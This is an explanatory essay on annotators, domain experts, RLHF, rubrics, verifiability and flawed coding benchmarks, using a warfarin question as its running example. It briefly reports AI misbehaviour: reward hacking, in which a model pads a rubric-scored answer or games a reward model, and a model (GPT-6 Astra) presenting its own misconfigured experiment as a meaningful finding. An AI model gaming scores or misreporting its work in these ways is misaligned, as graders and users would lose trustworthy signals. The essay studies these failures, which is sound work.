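# Who should produce and judge training data for advanced AI, and how much expertise it takes

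## What people contribute to the training and testing of AI models

AI developers pay people to write material that models learn from and to judge what the models produce. Research papers and job advertisements call these people labelers, raters, crowdworkers or tutors, but the general term is annotator. Some are general annotators, chosen for their care and literacy. Others are domain experts with training and work experience in the relevant field, such as a pharmacist for questions about drugs or a tax lawyer for questions about trusts.

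A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, nearly all of which people wrote for reasons other than training AI. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns a good deal of medicine and law but does not develop a consistent habit of answering questions. Given a patient's question, a freshly pretrained model may continue with more questions of the same sort, as a page on a health forum would. Developers therefore train it further on material that people have made for the purpose, and then test it on more such material.

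### One question at five points

Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, asks a chatbot whether she may also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She generally should not, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual substitute, although regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. Annotators can influence how a model handles this question in five ways, and each requires different knowledge.

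One way people contribute is by writing demonstrations, example answers for the model to imitate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained the language model GPT-3 to reproduce them, as the first step towards InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The writer of the demonstration about warfarin has to know the pharmacology, or know where to look it up and which source to trust, and be able to explain it to someone with a sore knee. If the writer leaves out the caveat about paracetamol, the model learns an answer without it, so a reviewer needs to know enough pharmacology to notice the omission.

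A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had annotators type a message, read two replies and pick the better one, after which the conversation went on from there. Ouyang and colleagues instead showed between four and nine replies at once and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In both projects the choices went into a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict them. It gives every reply *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and training makes the following quantity small, where *y*₁ is the reply that the annotator preferred and *y*₂ the one passed over:

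−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means about a 73% chance that an annotator would pick the higher-scoring reply. The developer then trains the original model to produce replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Through the scores, each annotator's choices affect training on many replies that no annotator reads.

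The person who writes the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin needs no medical knowledge, and a layperson may well phrase it more as a patient would. Judging the replies is harder without that knowledge. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the annotators often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Such a judge could easily choose a fluent but dangerous reply that allows the ibuprofen over a clumsy one that forbids it. The same researchers also found that a reward model scored a polished account of US presidential elections with wrong numbers much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. This case may overstate the problem, because people wrote both replies and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models. Ouyang and colleagues also had annotators mark,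 yes or no, whether an output "gives harmful advice". For the warfarin replies, a generalist would have to make a judgement that calls for a pharmacist's knowledge.

An annotator can write a task, which is a prompt together with a way of scoring attempts at it, without anyone having to write an ideal answer. The model makes many attempts, a program, another model or a person scores them, and training favours the attempts that scored well. In the simplest version, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about warfarin, and a program compares the model's choice with a reference answer that somebody prepared in advance. This is a verifiable task because it is easy to score reliably.

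More elaborate tasks take place in an RL environment, a simulated workspace where the model acts and earns a score. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a company that sells such environments, describes one in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project, then outlined the messages, emails and files that would have accompanied it. Models helped to fill in the documents, and engineers loaded them into copies of office applications. The model under training had to search this material and work out a tanker company's maximum liability under a particular statute. A similar pharmacy task might include warfarin on a hospital discharge list but omit it from the family doctor's notes, so that the model has to find it before replying. The writer of that task must know from experience how medical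 records go wrong. Grading it might need no medical expertise, because a program can check whether the model opened the discharge list and flagged the interaction.

A free-text reply to the patient is harder to score, so annotators write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A rubric for the warfarin question might give most of its points for advising against ibuprofen, give some for naming the signs of bleeding that call for urgent help, and deduct points for telling the patient to stop her warfarin. Foody compares this to a professor drawing up a marking scheme. Writing a rubric is harder than writing one good answer because the writer has to foresee several different good answers and dozens of possible mistakes. Once the rubric exists, a model or someone with less knowledge can often apply it. A careless rubric can lead to reward hacking, in which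 the model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For instance, if every warning sign earned a point, the best-scoring reply might list forty of them and make the advice hard to find.

The last type of contribution is writing benchmark questions, which developers use to measure and compare models and try to keep out of training. The writer must be certain that the answer is right and that no other answer is defensible, because a wrong answer in the key (a label error) penalizes models that answer correctly. The question should also be hard enough to distinguish one model from another. The interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin is standard textbook material, so a pharmacist writing for a benchmark would need a more obscure example, where mistakes in the key are also easier to make.

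### Producing, judging and holding a credential

People produce training data when they write demonstrations, and they judge when they choose between two replies. Writing a rubric involves both, since a rubric is a document made up of judgements. Meta's work on its chat models was an early case in which people's judgements remained useful after their demonstrations had begun to add less. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers had reviewed 180 examples by hand and found that answers from their partly trained model were "often competitive" with those written by annotators. They moved the effort into comparisons and eventually collected about 1.4 million.

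Two other projects had similar results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations, and found that crowdworkers preferred their model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time.

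These figures alone don't show that people recognize better work than they can write, or that a developer should therefore use them as judges. The Reddit summaries were written by the original posters, which is a modest standard to beat. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the 57%, and since their annotators mostly weren't checking facts, a fluent model could have won without being more accurate. Judges can check a summary against the original post, but they have nothing on the screen to check an answer about whether warfarin and ibuprofen can be taken together safely.

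"Expertise" can mean being able to do the work, as when a pharmacist writes a reply, or being able to tell good work from bad. Many people can tell that a translation into their own language is poor but could not have produced a better one. A clinician who writes excellent replies but has no practice at marking may miss an error that is stated confidently. Expertise can also mean a credential, such as a licence, a degree or a number of years in a post. Credentials are evidence of both abilities but do not guarantee either. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that professionals wrote from their own work, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management. It also put recruits through an interview, a training course and a quiz.

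### How the early projects chose their annotators

For OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues recruited general annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms to judge summaries. New annotators went through paid training, in which they could see for some pairs which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Inter-rater agreement, the share of items on which independent judges give the same verdict, would be 50% if judges guessed between two summaries. On one subset, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected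 one verdict per comparison so it could cover more comparisons. When researchers had discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%, so either discussion resolved much of the disagreement or one researcher simply persuaded the other.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they judged and wrote text. Candidates ranked model outputs and flagged sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers. They also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the answers out of seven, with a soft cutoff at six. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. These results are weak support for screening, but the test aimed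 largely at sensitivity to harmful text, which a general agreement rate hardly measures. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that leaving out annotators with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate.

Anthropic chose its annotators differently. Bai and colleagues began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and reviewed the roughly twenty people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and did not filter by agreement. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They also hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking, although so few people had produced most of it. These annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. The researchers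 called this poor, and suspected that the sample was an unlucky one. Open-ended chat also gives people more to disagree about than short summaries do, so the selection method does not explain all of the gap with OpenAI's 77%. A reward model trained on the data still picked the better reply in 86% of a separate set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where another group had reported a human average of 75%. Its confident mistakes there all involved well-written replies that were subtly wrong or misleading.

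Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right response to an annotator who disagrees with a developer's researchers depends on the annotator's role. If annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, disagreement is error; Coyne places both OpenAI projects in this category. If annotators supply independent evidence, as in Anthropic's project, the designers have reason to listen when they disagree, and should choose people who know the field when the evidence concerns facts. If annotators have authority as representatives of the public, a random or representative sample matters more than skill. These differences limit what the agreement rates can show. OpenAI's researchers could reasonably set the standard for a good summary of a Reddit post, but not for drug interactions, because an annotator who always agreed with them about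 warfarin might share their mistakes.

### Why demand moved towards specialists

As models improved at ordinary requests, general annotators had less to add. By 2023, Meta's annotators were no longer writing clearly better answers than the model. Comparing replies also gets harder when both are good. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had rated one reply significantly better, and 55% of the time when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Even the researchers on the summarization project agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained model.

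Models also took over some of the judging. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness using written principles. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the same shift in labeling large datasets, where models now do much of the simpler work that once took crowds of people. The study used a small amount of expert time, only on difficult cases, and had models use the experts' feedback to revise the codebook, the written instructions for labeling. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had developed by hand.

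Foody, who sells experts' work, says the shift away from crowdsourcing came as 2024 approached. Rutgers University, summarizing a study of data firms by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, reports that the leading developers now buy complex demonstrations of professional work, particularly in science, law, medicine and academic research. Elon Musk's company xAI made the change abruptly. It told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors and announced that it would enlarge its specialist team tenfold, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). But by June 2026 it had paused hiring for that team, according to Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026), so the announcement is better evidence of what xAI thought it needed than of what it did. The older kind of work also continues. Dawn's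 *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes workers sorting and annotating material so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports.

A developer that wants its model to answer the warfarin question well could have a pharmacist spend an hour on a demonstration, a comparison, a task, the rubric or the benchmark. A careful layperson or a short program would do some of this work just as well, but in other parts nobody would notice that a pharmacist was missing until a patient acted on the answer. The developer therefore needs to work out what expertise each piece of work requires.

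## When researchers can check the output themselves

A developer least needs outside specialists when its own staff can tell good output from bad, either by looking at it or by running a program they trust. For example, solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone who knows the rules can check the solution in a minute. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives more examples like this, along with some tasks that are harder to check than to do. Recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

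### What makes a task verifiable

Whether an output *y* is correct for a task *x* depends only on *x* and *y*. The true verdict, *V*(*x*, *y*), is 1 if the output does what the task requires and 0 if it doesn't. Developers usually can't compute *V* directly, so they rely on a grader to estimate it, often using material *z* that the model never sees, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. The task is verifiable if the grader's estimate, *G*(*x*, *y*, *z*), is easy to compute and almost always equals *V*(*x*, *y*). When the two differ, the grader has either accepted a wrong output (a false positive) or rejected a correct one (a false negative).

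Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: the grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

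When a pharmacist marks free-text replies about warfarin and ibuprofen, her marks may meet the criteria of objective truth and low noise, but she needs several minutes per reply and can read only one at a time. A program that searches each reply for the word "bleeding" could mark a million of them overnight, but researchers would learn very little from its marks about whether the advice was safe.

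Wei concludes from the five conditions that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law, and adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Nobody has a scale of verifiability on which to test the relationship, so "law" is a strong word for it. Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except continuous reward, and that AI has solved most of them. But he remarks that a benchmark without those properties would have had difficulty becoming popular. The sample therefore contains almost no tasks that are hard to verify, and can't show how AI would have done on them. He is more persuasive about the mechanism, which is that quick and accurate scoring lets a model learn from a very large number of attempts, with a useful signal from each.

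### Preparing the grader in advance

How hard a task is to check depends partly on how much work someone has done beforehand. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim gives the example of competition mathematics, where the answer is a short expression. A checker who has only the problem and a proposed answer must do almost as much work as a solver, but if the answer key is available, a program can compare the two expressions. Kim calls the key "privileged information" because nobody can easily derive it from the problem and the proposed answer. Test suites serve the same purpose for code. Wei notes that reading someone else's program to see whether it works is tedious, while running it against a good set of tests is quick.

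Preparing a reference answer in advance moves the expert's work to an earlier point. If a pharmacist spends three hours writing a multiple-choice question about a drug interaction, confirming the answer in the literature and ruling out the other options, the developer can then score ten thousand attempts without her. Reading each attempt herself, at five minutes apiece, would take her more than 800 hours. But a wrong reference answer would spoil all ten thousand scores, whereas a lapse of attention while marking one attempt would spoil only that score.

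The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a developer could get this way in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper of January 2025 that later appeared in Nature. Its researchers took a pretrained model and gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. They supplied no demonstrations of how to reason. A simple program awarded points for a correct final answer and for setting out the reasoning in the required format. For each question the model made a group of attempts, and training compared each attempt's score *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

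*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and attempts with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing from the question, so whoever chooses the questions must judge their difficulty as well as their answers.

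The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to more than 70% on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. According to the Nature version, training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That is more than five million scored attempts, which would take one person over forty working years at a minute each.

People had still done much of the work by writing the problems and answers, mostly for other purposes. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand worked examples that annotators had helped tidy, and later used reward models trained on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For mathematics and code, it used short programs to judge the output instead, because reward models invite reward hacking.

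### What it took to check three results in mathematics

DeepSeek could use competition problems because their answers were already known. In 2026, AI models settled problems whose answers nobody knew. These three results are useful for comparing what checkers need, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but checking each result required very different things of people.

The mathematician Terence Tao states the Jacobian conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. It is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others. The partial derivatives of such a map determine its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. In July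 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable. He announced it in a social media post that *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, in Monash Lens, describes as very casual.

A reader can check the counterexample by working out nine partial derivatives, combining them into the determinant and seeing that the variables cancel, then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point and so has no inverse. This takes university calculus and some patience, or a few lines of code like those in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

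Several people also checked the map with proof assistants, programs that confirm that every step of a proof follows from stated definitions and axioms. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement, and checks in another one, Lean, appeared the same day. Such a check doesn't establish that the formal statement is the one people care about. A polynomial determinant that is never zero has to be constant over the complex numbers, but not over the real numbers, and in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found a counterexample to the real version that requires only a determinant that is never zero. A formal statement that used real numbers and left out the word "constant" would therefore have described a problem solved decades earlier. Anyone who knows the conjecture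 can guard against this by reading a few lines. Specialist knowledge went mainly into choosing the question, and Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting it.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is harder to confirm. It is the smallest number ω for which two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in roughly *n*^ω arithmetic steps when *n* is very large. The method taught in school takes *n*³. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that takes about *n*^2.25 steps, and that outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

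Running the method on a computer would confirm that it multiplies matrices correctly, but not how the number of steps grows for matrices too large for any machine. The claim that no faster method exists is even harder to test, because it covers methods nobody has thought of. Lean can check the proof, so a person doesn't have to follow the argument, but someone still has to read the definitions and confirm that they count the right operations and cover every method. Researchers had earlier proved lower bounds for particular families of methods, and Lean would also accept a correct proof of such a limited theorem. A reader needs to know the theory of algebraic algorithms to spot the difference, but checking the statement may take only an afternoon, whereas checking the full proof would have taken weeks.

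For Erdős's unit distance problem, the checkers had to read the proof. The question is how many pairs among *n* points on a sheet of paper can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The number of such pairs in his grid grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

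A child can understand the question behind the unit distance conjecture. But the conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so counting the unit distances in a single arrangement, which a short program can do, cannot refute it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, shortened it and commented on it. Their companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, traces the argument to earlier ideas of Golod and Shafarevich, Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and others. These ideas come from algebraic number theory, which someone who studies arrangements of points would not necessarily know, so OpenAI needed number theorists to check a result in geometry.

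It also needed them to judge how much the result is worth, which no proof assistant can do. Scientific American reports in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof that Erdős had been right would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample. So even in mathematics, only the truth of a finished result comes close to meeting Wei's conditions. People who know the field still have to judge whether a problem deserves the effort and whether a proof explains anything.

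### Software, the researchers' own field

People who build AI models write software for a living, so code is where they should find it easiest to manage without outside help. They can read it and run it, and programmers have been writing tests for decades. But Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists whether code passes a specific test among the things that are easy to verify, and whether it fulfils a specification among the things that are hard to verify.

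SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses tests to grade code written by models. Each problem started as an issue (a reported fault or a request) in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. Some of the tests, which are hidden from the model, fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Developers used this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified, to measure most of the coding models that followed.

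By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would crash before the test had begun. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single fault in a function for finding modular roots, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

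The 59.4% applies to a group of problems chosen because a good model kept failing them. The flawed ones make up about 16% of all 500 problems, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. That is still well above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter name from the release notes of a later version of the software. Because of the flawed tests, the score partly measured what a model had memorized.

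OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, found 200. OpenAI's explanation is that the tests were made for a different purpose. A programmer who submits a change writes tests to show that the change works, not to judge other people's solutions to the same problem. Although competent people wrote the tests and screened them for SWE-bench Verified, it took several more rounds of paid review to find out how often they failed.

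Those flaws led tests to understate models' ability, but tests can also overstate it by accepting code that a project would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR measured the models against that rate. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not properly solve the problem.

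For its comparison, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models got one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid changes in only 1 of 27 issues, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Much of the difference is probably due to the samples, since OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing.

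The coding company Cognition tried to build a grader that judges code changes as a project's maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, developed with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers defined what "mergeable" meant in their own project and turned that definition into tests and rubrics. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and other solutions receive a weighted total of the rubric items they meet.

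Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added 43% more blockers and placed more weight on requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. For example, the prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A good engineer would look for it and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at the October launch, compared with 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. But one of its findings is consistent with METR's 68%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, because closer review kept finding edge cases in the accepted code.

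Cognition's researchers are engineers, and they reviewed every task by hand. They still went to the projects' maintainers, because a good programmer from outside doesn't know which helper function a project expects its contributors to reuse, or which shortcut caused trouble three years ago. The work requires narrower expertise than the term "software engineer" suggests. But once the maintainers had put 40 hours into a task, Cognition could run any number of models on it without asking them again.

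### When the judges do the work every day

Epoch AI graded models on work that its own employees do. Its earlier essay, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, had suggested that people regularly test AI on tasks from their real jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported on a larger trial with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch then graded the results against rubrics listing what it expects from human staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

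Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. A second round in November tested six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reported that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two newer models score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings.

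Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models score higher on benchmarks than results like these would suggest. Benchmark designers often aim to compare new models with old ones, and don't base the pass mark on what an employer would accept. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test. A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because a model may meet the easy rubric items and miss those that decide whether the work is usable. Epoch would have sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

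One failure shows that the judges had to know how experiments on models are set up. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. The write-up would have looked plausible to a reader who didn't ask about the setup, but Epoch's researchers knew to ask because they run such experiments themselves.

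This is the most direct way to check one's own output, but it takes a lot of staff time. Epoch covered only a few kinds of work at one small organization, and its staff graded the results by hand, which no developer could do for five million training attempts. The trial is better suited to showing where faster grading methods give misleading results than to replacing them. It can also show when a task no longer needs a person. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

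### Is checking generally easier than doing?

These cases reflect an older disagreement about how often people can rely on checking. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has long expected that people could hand much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems and check the results. His reason, in short, is that "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong as a general rule and attributes much of his disagreement with Christiano to it.

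Wentworth starts from computer science, where the intuition that checking is easier than solving has a precise form. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most experts believe that some of them take far longer to solve. But problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Wentworth thinks most practical problems lie outside NP. He can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, and if someone gave him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. Similarly, a desk and chair might put the neck at a slightly awkward angle. The buyer adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later and may never connect the two. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that customers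 don't notice when they buy.

People who lean towards Christiano's side answer that Wentworth has changed the claim, which was that checking is *easier* than making, not that it is easy. Most people couldn't build a chair, but they can tell whether one is comfortable by sitting in it, and they are much better off buying chairs than making their own. Wentworth replies that a single hard-to-check property is enough for his argument about dangerous AI systems, if people's survival depends on it.

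A developer deciding whom to hire has a narrower problem than either of them, and the evidence from software partly supports both. Experienced engineers screened SWE-bench Verified and let through many faults that they hadn't known to look for, as Wentworth would predict. When OpenAI and METR later paid people to look more closely, those people found the faults without having to write a new benchmark. So whether a checker knows what could be wrong is a better guide to hiring than whether checking is easier than making. A student knows enough to check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because the definition lists everything that could be wrong. A change to a large codebase may need to be checked by its maintainer, and engineering experience won't help someone check a reply about warfarin.

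If models learn fastest where their work is easy to check, their abilities should become uneven. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that this has happened, with a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Epoch's results support the claim that there is a gap, since its models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Whether the gap is growing is less certain. METR found that the share of changes its maintainers would merge rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Claude Fable's average on Epoch's tasks, which no program could grade, also rose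 from 65% to about 82% in a single version, though this comparison holds only if Epoch kept its tasks and rubrics the same between October and November.

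## What people without specialist training can judge

When a developer's own staff can't check an output, or have too many to check, general annotators are the next cheapest judges. They charge far less than pharmacists or lawyers, so a developer can have several of them judge the same item. Whether several opinions make up for the missing training depends on the kind of mistakes the annotators make.

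### Pooling several opinions

The classic evidence in favour of general annotators comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, they took five language tasks that experts had already labeled, put them on Mechanical Turk and collected ten independent answers to each item. In one task, annotators read a news headline and rated from 0 to 100 how much anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise it expressed. Across the six emotions, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The figure was 0.42 for one non-expert and 0.59 for the averaged ratings of four. Matching one expert took two non-experts for anger and nine for surprise, while for fear even ten fell slightly short.

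In another task, non-experts chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the experts' answer only once, on a sentence that began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The official label, head of a company, was wrong, and nine of the ten annotators had voted against it. When non-experts judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote matched the official answer 89.7% of the time, a little below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

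These tasks suited the annotators well because any fluent reader knows what "president" can mean and whether a headline is sad. The experts' advantage was mostly practice and consistency. Averaging ratings can make up for inconsistency, because one person's careless high rating offsets another's careless low one.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out its properties in 1785. If each of five judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent of each other, then

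P(majority is right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The chance that a majority of five judges is right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 25 judges about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. Adding judges makes the more popular answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. So before paying for more votes, a developer needs some evidence that its annotators do better than chance on that kind of question. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any wrong answer.

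Independence is the harder condition to meet. People buy ibuprofen without a prescription and tend to think of it as harmless, so five laypeople judging a reply about taking it with warfarin could easily all make the same mistake. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time overall, but that a common misconception lowers this to 20% on a fifth of the questions, while they are right 82.5% of the time on the rest. A majority of five is then right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. Adding judges can't raise that above 80%, because a larger group is even more likely to get the misconception questions wrong. Inter-rater agreement wouldn't expose the problem, because two of these judges would agree on 68% of the misconception questions and 71% of the others.

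### When time and a search engine are not enough

A careful person without training can look things up. GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, partly tested how well this works. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. Each question was written by a specialist who had a PhD or was studying for one. A second specialist in the field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third answered the new version. Then three people with similar qualifications in other fields tried to answer it with full access to the web. The writers earned bonuses when the specialists answered correctly and the outsiders didn't.

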